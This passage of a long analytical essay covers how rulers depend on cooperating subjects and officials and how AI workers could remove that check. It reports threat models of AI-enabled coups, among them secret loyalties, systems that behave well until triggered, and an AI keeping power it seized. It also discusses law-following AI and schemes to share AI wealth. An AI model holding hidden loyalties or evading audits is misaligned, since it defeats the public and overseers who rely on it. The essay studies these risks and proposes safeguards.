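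The ruler's wealth does not appear in this reasoning, so multiplying it by 100 would not by itself make her less safe, though it could do so indirectly. With the numbers above, B would desert A for any payment above 2. A ruler who lives off his subjects has to raise that money from them, but one with a large income of his own can easily afford to pay B to acquiesce every year.

The reasoning also fails if B never expects to be a victim. If the ruler shares B's religion and has robbed only people of A's religion, B can stand by for generations. The two groups may also disagree about what counts as a violation, since B may think a special tax on A is fair. Weingast thought such differences were hard for citizens to resolve without some central agreement. Constitutions and pacts between leaders can help by stating in advance what everyone should resist.

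He applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, the Crown attacked the Whigs while their rivals, the Tories, went along with it. James II then turned on the Tories' privileges, and the two parties joined forces to replace him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed what a king must not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognise future offences.

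Laboratory experiments with a version of this game suggest that communication helps deter leaders from dividing their subordinates. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, had small groups rather than individuals make each decision. Leaders tried to divide their subordinates, and subordinates resisted, as often as when individuals played. Communication helped deter leaders whether groups or individuals played. In earlier experiments, it had helped even where it should have made no difference to purely self-interested players, partly because some people who gained from a leader's offence still opposed it. However, subordinates in a laboratory risk only a little money, and real rulers can restrict communication, for example by closing newspapers.

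According to *Logic of commitment*, a chapter on the rule of law, citizens who enforce the law collectively can't abandon the legal system whenever one law is inconvenient, because they would lose the ability to rely on one another when the law serves them. A group may therefore help enforce a law that harms it, provided that the system as a whole serves it well enough. The chapter describes this as useful for compromise, since each group can keep the provisions it cares about most by accepting others it mildly dislikes. The arrangement is less attractive to a group that gets little from it.

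### Soldiers and officials

Citizens in Weingast's model act as whole groups, but most people deal with a ruler only through tax collectors or soldiers, who may or may not carry out his orders.

A ruler has to persuade supporters to work for him, and this gives him a reason to accept limits. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, starts from a leader's temptation to break costly promises to past supporters. Suppose a rebel leader promises 100 followers a farm each if he wins. After the victory, each farm he keeps makes him richer. If he cheats one man and the other 99 never hear of it, he loses only that man's support. The followers can foresee this, so few will fight for him.

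Myerson argues that a leader can recruit more support by organising his followers into a court that could depose him. If the 100 followers meet regularly and hear each other's complaints, a leader who cheats one of them risks losing the support of all of them, so they can believe his promises. This partly answers Hobbes's argument that nobody could enforce the sovereign's promises. The court doesn't protect peasants outside it, though, unless some member cares about them.

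Officials who receive an unlawful order have a coordination problem like the one Weingast's groups face. A minister can dismiss and replace one clerk who refuses to draw up a list of people to arrest, but if most of the office refuses, he may be left without the list or anyone to carry out the dismissals.

Suppose an official who refuses an order suffers a harm of 10 if too few colleagues join her and none if enough do. Obeying brings a harm of 4 either way, from a bad conscience and the risk of a trial under a later government. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that enough colleagues will refuse, her expected harm from refusing is 5, so she obeys. At 70% it is 3, so she refuses. The order can fail because officials think it more likely that enough colleagues will refuse, even if none of them becomes braver or richer.

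Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that law limits rulers partly by helping officials predict what their colleagues will do when told to violate rights. Officials can predict this when everybody knows which government actions are legitimate and knows that everybody else knows. Publicising human rights law can therefore affect a government's behaviour even if no court ever hears a case. The argument is theoretical, and publicity can also have the opposite effect. If a government announces every week that loyal officials obey, each official may expect the others to obey.

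Ordinary people can influence officials without authority over them. *The political power of civil society* (Desierto and Koyama) distinguishes political actors, who can join the opposition and weaken the ruler directly, from ordinary citizens, who can't. In its model, citizens' discontent makes governing more expensive, and political actors defect if it becomes expensive enough. The most effective organisations include both groups. For example, a church attended by weavers and colonels would be more dangerous to a bad ruler than a weavers' club of the same size.

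The best-known evidence on defection comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state, and recorded whether each was mainly violent or nonviolent and whether it achieved its aim. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

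Chenoweth and Stephan attributed much of the difference to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign drew about 200,000 people, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because parents, the elderly and the cautious can join a strike or a march. A large and varied crowd has more ties to the people guarding the regime. Chenoweth and Stephan also found that campaigns succeeded more often when members of the security forces broke with the government. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against President Ferdinand Marcos, huge crowds surrounded the rebels' camps, and the troops sent against them refused to fire.

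Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent movements included stone-throwing and arson, which may have contributed to their success. Organisers may also choose peaceful methods mainly where they already have a good chance of success, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. Similarly, soldiers have more reason to defect when the government is about to fall, so the numbers can't be used to work out how often defections caused the fall.

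The record has also become worse for protesters. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth thought that recent movements had been smaller at their peak and that governments had learned to respond more cleverly. Even if defections bring governments down, rulers can study what causes people to defect.

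### Rulers who need fewer people

All these protections depend on the ruler needing people. Writing for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI systems more capable than humans could remove that need. In their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they point out that even dictators rely on others today, since military force requires personnel and government action requires civil servants.

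Consider a government with 1,000 staff that needs 800 of them to carry out a particular order. If 201 refuse, the order fails. Now suppose AI systems that always obey replace some of the staff, one for one.

| Work done by AI | People left | Refusals needed to stop the order | As a share of the people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 201 | 20% |
| Half | 500 | 201 | 40% |
| Three-quarters | 250 | 201 | 80% |
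| Four-fifths | 200 | No number is enough | None |

If three people in ten would refuse, the order fails in the first row, with 300 refusals, but succeeds in the second, with 150. Refusal can therefore become ineffective long before AI has replaced everyone. The government's wealth and each remaining employee's willingness to refuse are the same in every row.

Davidson and his co-authors think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects that build the most advanced AI systems are the most likely to attempt such a coup. They warn that it could happen even in established democracies. Forethought groups the dangers into three kinds. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that would help them seize power, such as superhuman strategy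 or weapons development.

Loyalty can be built in openly, as when a government trains its military systems to obey the head of state above the law. This abolishes the soldier's right to refuse, perhaps through an official decision that looks like good discipline. Systems with a secret loyalty would behave as their users expected while serving somebody else, possibly a person at the company that made them. With exclusive access, the systems might have no unusual loyalty at all, and the danger would be that nobody else had anything comparable to defend themselves with.

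The report proposes safeguards for each. AI projects should make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several other parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

*Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders who use that many people have to persuade them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The survey also describes slower routes to concentrated power that involve no coup. Some people might become rich enough to bypass institutions, or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening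 and organise against it.

Olson's argument also applies here, because healthy and contented citizens currently work more productively and pay more tax, which gives a government a selfish reason to look after them. 80,000 Hours points out that this reason would disappear if AI companies paid nearly all the tax. Suppose a government raises 90 of its 100 units of revenue from workers, and a policy that would please the AI companies would cut workers' earnings by a third. The government would lose 30 units of revenue. If workers supplied only 3 of the 100 units, it would lose 1. Elections would still give the government a reason to look after workers.

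Events may not go that far, for several reasons. 80,000 Hours itself notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that people who are powerful today would fight hard to keep what they have. Strong commercial competition could put capable AI in many hands, and laggards could catch up with the leaders. AI could also help citizens by making governments more transparent or by gathering people's preferences more often than elections do. However, the survey also raises the concerns that very fast progress would make election cycles too slow to matter and that people in authority could remove inconvenient safeguards.

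Anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would also take a large risk, because an AI that could seize a country for them could perhaps keep it. A reader who discussed *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could hardly use humans to control it at the same time. This risk ought to deter careful plotters, but many plotters in the past have been careless, and everyone else would gain little from the plotter's loss if the AI kept control.

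### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes a remedy for the danger that AI systems will obey any order. It argues that the law should require AI agents, especially those working for governments, to be designed to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. It calls an agent without such limits an "AI henchman". Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties without being legal persons with rights, so that courts could decide what an agent must not do.

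In the government with 1,000 staff, law-following systems would restore the protection that automation removed, and might improve on it. People refuse an unlawful order only if they are brave or expect others to refuse too. A well-built system would have no job to lose and no family to threaten, and it would not need to guess whether its colleagues would refuse.

The protection would also be more uniform than human conscience, which could be dangerous. Soldiers come from different families and have different opinions about an order, but copies of one AI model are likely to make the same judgment, so an error in training, or a deliberate change to it, would affect them all. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk. Suppose AI does the work of 900 of the 1,000 staff, and carrying out an order takes 800. If one supplier provides all 900 systems and they obey, the order succeeds even if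 the 100 remaining people refuse. If three suppliers provide 300 each and one supplier's systems refuse, at most 700 are left to carry out the order, and it fails.

Each of those three suppliers could also stop a lawful order. A government that had to defend the country might find that a company's training decisions, or an opponent's hackers, had disabled its army. Any arrangement that makes refusal effective gives somebody a veto, and the people who hold it may be no more trustworthy than the ruler.

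Laws do not settle everything that an AI system would have to decide. Lawyers disagree about emergency powers, and a system can't wait two years for a supreme court ruling. If it follows the government's legal advisers, a ruler can appoint advisers who approve whatever he wants. If it follows its own reading of the law, its makers gain some of a judge's power. A ruler with a loyal majority in parliament can also change the law first, and the system would then carry out the new one. Some soldiers would still refuse, for reasons unrelated to the law.

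Checking whether a system would refuse unlawful orders is harder than requiring it to. Testers can give it such orders in a simulation, but a system with a secret loyalty might behave well until it received a particular signal. They also need to know that the system they tested is the one in use, that nobody has retrained it since, and that its operators can't switch to another. This requires access to the system and its training records, which military secrecy makes difficult. If the testers work for the person whose orders the system should refuse, that person can dismiss them.

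A human soldier can refuse an order without anyone having given him that ability, and his commander can't remove it with an update. An AI system can refuse because somebody built it to, so that ability lasts only while the people who control the system want it or can't remove it. Madison faced the same question of who can stop the people in control, and he tried to answer it by setting officials against one another. One could apply his method by requiring several bodies, such as a ministry, a parliamentary committee and a court, to approve any change to the most important AI systems. As in his plan, each body would need both the means to object and some reason to.

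Existing law covers little of this. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers. Those protections could help an employee expose an AI system's secret loyalty. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so it does not directly regulate whom a system obeys.

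A dispute between the American government and the AI developer Anthropic in February 2026 showed the limits of a single refusal. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic would not give way, the government told federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once, and said it contained similar limits.

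The government's supporters could reasonably say that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide how to defend the country, within the law. Anthropic's supporters could reply that a promise to act lawfully means little if the government alone judges what is lawful and the public can't see what the systems do. Both concerns involve the lack of an outside body that could inspect military AI and enforce its findings.

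The companies' position also resembled that of Weingast's two groups. A supplier that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor. Several suppliers can impose a limit by refusing the same thing, provided each expects the others to hold to it and the government can't build what it needs itself.

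## Promises of shared AI wealth, 2021 to 2026

The heads of both companies in that dispute have written about how everyone could share in the wealth from AI. Sharing can mean handing out income, ownership or control. A landlord who halves a tenant's rent leaves her with more to spend. If he sells her a tenth of the building, she becomes an owner, but she has some control only if he needs her agreement for decisions such as putting a nightclub on the ground floor.

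### What the proposals hand out

Sam Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, set out the best-known plan in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected software to do more and more of people's work, shifting power from labour to capital and leaving most people worse off unless governments changed their policies. He proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay every adult citizen a yearly sum in dollars and shares. Each year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in their own shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars.

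Altman estimated the payment at about $13,500 a year after a decade. He assumed that American companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion would double in value, and that the tax would lower those values by 15%. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it divided among 250 million adults is $13,600. If the fund passed on whatever it received, about $8,500 of each payment would be in shares.

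The shares could matter more than the dollars, because citizens who kept all of them would together own about 22% of these companies after ten years and just over half after 28. But Altman would have banned people only from selling their future payments, not the shares they had already received, and anyone behind with the rent would presumably sell those. He wanted people to own shares so that they would want companies to do well, which doesn't require giving them any say in what the companies do. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. He described the bargain as "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one". Under it, the minimum could rise every year while the gap between the minimum and the richest people grew.

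Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote mostly about medicine and growth in poor countries in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In what he called a dream scenario, those countries would grow by 20% a year. At that rate, GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to $12,400 in ten years. If GDP per person in the United States grew by 10% a year from $75,000, it would reach about $195,000 over the same period. The American figure would then be 16 times the African one instead of 37 times, but the gap would have widened from $73,000 to $182,000.

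Amodei was much less hopeful about security. He saw "no strong reason" to think that AI would favour peace and democracy as it would favour health, because conflict has two sides and AI can help either side. He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Its adversaries would eventually do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". The recipients would receive these benefits partly in exchange for accepting a weaker position.

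He did think that richer, healthier and better-educated people might be more inclined towards democracy, and that an AI adviser that dictators couldn't block might help dissidents organise. Within rich countries, he suspected that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of a solution.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, thought AI might bring enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. They also listed among the dangers "human takeover" by whoever controls the most advanced AI. Unlike Altman and Amodei, they proposed sharing control, by making agreements in advance to share power, keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, and spreading data centres across democratic countries. They thought power-sharing agreements would be possible only beforehand. Two governments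 that each think they have an even chance of ending up in front might agree to share, but once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to.

Altman came closer to sharing capacity in *Three Observations* (2025), where he worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power for running AI. If the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents were divided equally, about 480 people would share each one. People could use their share to run a business or a political campaign, but the owner of the data centre could still switch it off.

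In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of proposals, which its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund that, according to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay them the returns directly. The Decoder reported that the proposals also admit the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* names the oil-financed funds of Norway and Alaska as possible models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 outside projects working on ideas of this kind.

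Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (2026), describe a plan of Altman's in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give the American government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. They object that the fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Divided among the 250 million adults Altman counted, that would be $560 each per year, about 4% of what he promised in 2021.

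Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, worth $7 trillion. Some owners have promised shares voluntarily. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and that Elon Musk says he will give every American child one share in his company SpaceX.

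Owning half of a company does not always give the owner half of the votes. Some technology companies issue shares with different numbers of votes so that their founders can stay in charge. Suppose the founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares have one vote each. A government that acquired 50 of the one-vote shares would own half the company but have only 50 of the 190 votes, or about 26%. Officials would cast those votes, so citizens would influence the company only as much as they influenced the officials.

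Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. Public stakes may have that effect whatever the companies intend. If a rule that made AI safer also cut share prices, a government that paid its voters dividends from those shares would be slower to pass it. The public could then have less control as an owner than it had as a regulator.

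| Proposal | Income or goods | Ownership | Control over how others use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund | About $13,500 a year for each adult | Shares for each adult | Only through any votes the shares carry |
| Amodei's coalition | Medicine, growth and other benefits | None | The coalition keeps it |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Abundance for everyone | Not the main concern | Shared by agreement, with wide access to the best systems |
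| A compute budget | Whatever people make with it | None | None, except over one's own allowance |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Returns paid to citizens | A stake held through the fund | Depends on who casts the fund's votes |
| 5% of six companies | About $560 a year for each adult for ten years | Shares held by the government | Little |
| Sanders's 50% | Dividends | Half of each company | Possibly a veto, used by officials |

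### Living well without a say

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that people could live comfortably on such payments and still lose most of their influence. Their title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens and so listens to them less. They think AI would remove the selfish reason that Olson's rulers had for looking after their subjects, and that workers could no longer force rulers to do so by striking.

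Drago and Laine also expected AI to make money more powerful. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, had much more money than SpaceX for most of its history but still fell far behind, because talent and commitment are hard to buy. Someone with enough chips can run as many copies of a talented AI system as they like. Baldwin had criticised scholars for exaggerating how easily one kind of power converts into another. AI might make that conversion easy for people with capital, while people who have only their labour would be able to get less and less with it.

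Jan Kulveit and five co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without supposing that anybody seizes power. According to Mohseni's summary in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), they argued that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and his co-authors thought that losing influence in one area would weaken people in the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers has more to spend on lobbying, and the laws it obtains may make it richer still.

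Pensioners in most rich democracies live on transfers but seem to keep their political influence, since few politicians dare to cut their pensions. They vote in large numbers, and the people who pay for them have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. People living on shared AI wealth would also be protected by their votes for as long as elections decide who governs. But the people who control that wealth would not expect to become recipients, so they would lack taxpayers' personal interest in keeping the payments going.

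The evidence from oil is also mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who had followed individual countries over long periods, found little sign of such an effect. Norway has a huge oil fund and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Its citizens also still work, pay taxes and staff the army, and no government has yet been able to do without all three at once.

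### A bargain with people who need nobody

Mohseni's preprint models the worry as bargaining between humans and AI. He allows that the model also applies if AI remains a tool. The stronger party is then the people who control the AI, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else.

The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Before AI, the recipients had all of it. AI makes each unit *s* times as productive when they use it, so they need only 1/*s* of the stock to live as well as before, or a tenth if *s* is 10.

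The controllers could produce K if they used all the resources themselves. Suppose they neither need the recipients nor care about them. Leaving the recipients a share *x* then costs the controllers *x* times K. If the controllers refuse, the recipients can strike back, perhaps with lawsuits, sabotage or a revolt, at a cost to the controllers of *c*. The controllers will therefore accept a deal only if *x* is less than *c*/K. A deal that also leaves recipients better off than before AI can exist only if

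1/*s* < *c*/K

Mohseni writes the right-hand side as a single fraction, the cost of conflict as a proportion of output. Writing it as *c*/K shows more clearly what happens as the controllers grow. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | *s* | *c* | K | Share recipients need | Most that controllers will give up | Can a good deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10% | 20% | Yes |
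| Controllers' output grows tenfold | 10 | 2 | 100 | 10% | 2% | No |
| Recipients' productivity then grows fivefold | 50 | 2 | 100 | 2% | 2% | No, but only just |
| It grows a little more | 60 | 2 | 100 | 1.7% | 2% | Yes |
| Instead, the cost recipients can impose grows tenfold | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10% | 20% | Yes |

In the second row, the recipients are as productive as before and can do as much damage, but the controllers have grown so much that this damage no longer threatens them.

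The condition is equivalent to *s* times *c* being greater than K, so over time the product of *s* and *c* has to keep up with K. Suppose K grows by 50% a year, *s* by 20% and *c* by 10%. The product then grows by 32% a year and, starting from the first row, the room for a good deal disappears in the sixth year. If *c* grew by 30% a year instead, the product would grow by 56% and the room would never disappear. Recipients don't have to become as rich as controllers, as the simplest version of the growth claim might suggest. But if the harm they can do stays the same, their productivity has to grow as fast as the controllers' output.

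Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient for the recipients to do well. Suppose that in the first row a breakdown would leave them with 40% of their old living standard, which 4% of the resources could also provide. Any share between 4% and 20% is then better for both sides than a breakdown, but only a share above 10% makes the recipients better off than they were before AI. If the controllers bargain well, the recipients may get 5%. Mohseni stresses that an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides while leaving the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. Predicting which share the sides would settle on requires adding assumptions about bargaining to the model.

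The starting point suits AI systems better than controllers, because AI systems owned nothing before they existed, while many controllers were already rich. If the recipients had only half the resources before AI, they would now need 5% instead of 10%. In the table's first row, a good deal would then remain possible until K reached 40 instead of 20.

The model also shows why a promise may not last. Suppose the controllers promise, when K is 10, to leave the recipients a tenth of the resources forever. Keeping the promise means giving up 1 and breaking it means losing 2, so they keep it. When K reaches 100, keeping it means giving up 10 and breaking it still means losing 2, so they break it. Mohseni therefore recommends binding the stronger side while the weaker still has leverage. Altman suggested starting with small payments and charging the full 2.5% only after the economy had grown by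 half. This would be easier to get through Congress but would delay most of the payment. Shares that people already hold are safer than a promise of dividends, because the controllers would have to take the shares back.

A penalty set as a fraction of output would not fade in the same way, as long as somebody could enforce it. If a court could take 15% of whatever the controllers produced, breaking the promise would cost them 15 when K was 100. This is one reason to fine large companies a percentage of their turnover instead of a fixed sum.

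People who think that human work will stay valuable can reply that the controllers would lose that work if bargaining failed. In the model, this adds to the recipients' leverage. When *s* is 10 and K is 100, the recipients can threaten only 2% of output, so their cooperation must be worth more than another 8% of output, which requires more than people remaining useful at something.

The people who do the work do not always have leverage either. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the controllers need, each ends up with no more than it would get without a deal, because the controllers can go to another group. Malaysia has a mild version of this problem. According to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agreed in principle with Sanders's idea, and his government was already imposing conditions on foreign investors.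 Google, which is investing $15 billion there, is to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply and train 1,000 Malaysians in AI. If a neighbouring country offered equally good sites and asked for less, Malaysia would find it harder to ask for more. The two countries could set their demands jointly, as oil producers have done.

Mohseni assumes that AI's dependence on people will fall as it improves, and that the harm people can do will shrink relative to its output. Neither is a result of the model. If new kinds of work keep appearing for people, or if a modern economy becomes easier to sabotage as it grows, the situation in the table's second row may never occur.

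### Whether plenty protects people

As controllers grow richer, they can help others more by giving away the same share of their wealth. In the running example, controllers who gave away 1% of their 100 at the start would raise the recipients' 10 by a tenth. Years later, giving away 1% of their 10,000 would double the recipients' 100, and even a slightly kind controller might do that.

Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheap to satisfy, but objects that it gives an uncaring controller no reason to satisfy them. Whether people do become cheaper also depends on the measure. To keep recipients at their old living standard, controllers give up output equal to K divided by *s*. This is 1 when both are 10, but 10 if K rises to 100 and *s* stays at 10. By this measure, people become cheaper to keep only if their own productivity (*s*) grows faster than the controllers' (K).

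The same ratio determines the least weight the controllers must put on the recipients' welfare, compared with their own output, before they would willingly leave the recipients enough. With the numbers above, Mohseni calculates that this weight is 61% at the start and 94% if only K grows tenfold. If *s* also grows tenfold, it stays at 61%. He warns that the percentages depend on the units, but the comparison between them doesn't.

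Technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point, and controllers want these resources too. Suppose a region has 100 units of electricity, and recipients and controllers spend the same share of their capacity on it. The recipients get 9.1 units at the start and 1 unit years later, although their income has risen tenfold. The supply would have to grow about ninefold for them to get as much as before. Growth in the energy supply therefore protects recipients better than growth in their incomes.

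A satisfied controller might have no motive to harm anybody. Matthew Barnett made this argument about AI in 2024, and Mohseni accepts part of it. If the stronger side can get everything it wants without taking what the weaker side has, the weaker side keeps its old living standard even without a deal. Such satisfaction seems more plausible for people than for an AI with an open-ended goal, because one person can use only a limited number of houses.

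But a controller who would be content alone may not feel able to stop if he has rivals. Suppose two controllers each double whatever they reinvest every year, but one gives 10% of his output to recipients and the other gives nothing. After ten years the generous one has only 35% as much as the other. Mohseni finds the same pattern among competing AI systems, where those that leave nothing for people spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give. With a 10% share, inspectors who catch half of the controllers who give nothing must take at least 20% of the output of each one they catch. A country can do this by taxing all its companies, but no one can do it to rival countries, and Amodei's coalition would be competing with some of them.

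A controller can also wish recipients well but refuse to let them correct him. Mohseni considers people who value both their own consumption and the ability to correct the stronger side. Growth doesn't give them this ability, because the stronger side loses something whenever they use it. The more effective the correction, the more the stronger side must care about them to accept it. A controller may therefore grant a generous income more readily than a vote that could stop his plans, leaving recipients with the comfortable life without influence that Drago and Laine described.

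### Tools of their own

Recipients would get AI as well as money. In Mohseni's model, AI tools make recipients more productive and may also help them impose costs, for instance by organising a boycott or preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI says a billion people already use ChatGPT.

People don't all get the same benefit from AI. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that a typical "power user" uses seven times as much computing as a typical user. It predicts that AI can raise the floor for everyone while also raising the ceiling, and Altman made a similar prediction in 2021. Users would gain in absolute terms, but when two sides compete, AI may help the better-equipped side more.

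Most people use the best AI systems through the companies that run them, which can limit or withdraw access. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the trained system for anyone to download. A copy running on a recipient's own machine is hard to take back, so the capabilities of these models are a rough guide to what recipients could do without permission from those who control the best systems.

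If the best closed model, one whose developer keeps it private, scores 60 on a test and the best open model scores 48, that doesn't mean the open model can do only four-fifths of what the closed one can. For some purposes, the gap doesn't matter. If an open model can explain a forty-page filing to a tenant, she understands it equally well whether or not her landlord has a better model. In a contest, the importance of the gap depends on what the better model adds. Both models may find the strongest argument in a simple lease case, but the better one may find a flaw in an opponent's software that the weaker one misses.

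Suppose open models always stay one year behind, and the best models become twice as useful every year. The recipients would always have models half as useful as the controllers', so their share would stay the same, but the difference would double every year. Whether the recipients became less safe would depend on whether the share or the difference decides the contest, as it did with armies. A year might also be long enough for the controllers to do something that the recipients could not undo once their own models reached the same level.

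Controllers would also have far more chips. If they can run 10,000 copies of a model and the recipients can run 100, publishing the best model would remove the difference in quality, but the controllers would still run a hundred times as many copies. A compute budget would reduce that gap, but only while the owners of the data centres kept to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to spread data centres across democratic countries would give more governments the means to keep their own data centres running.
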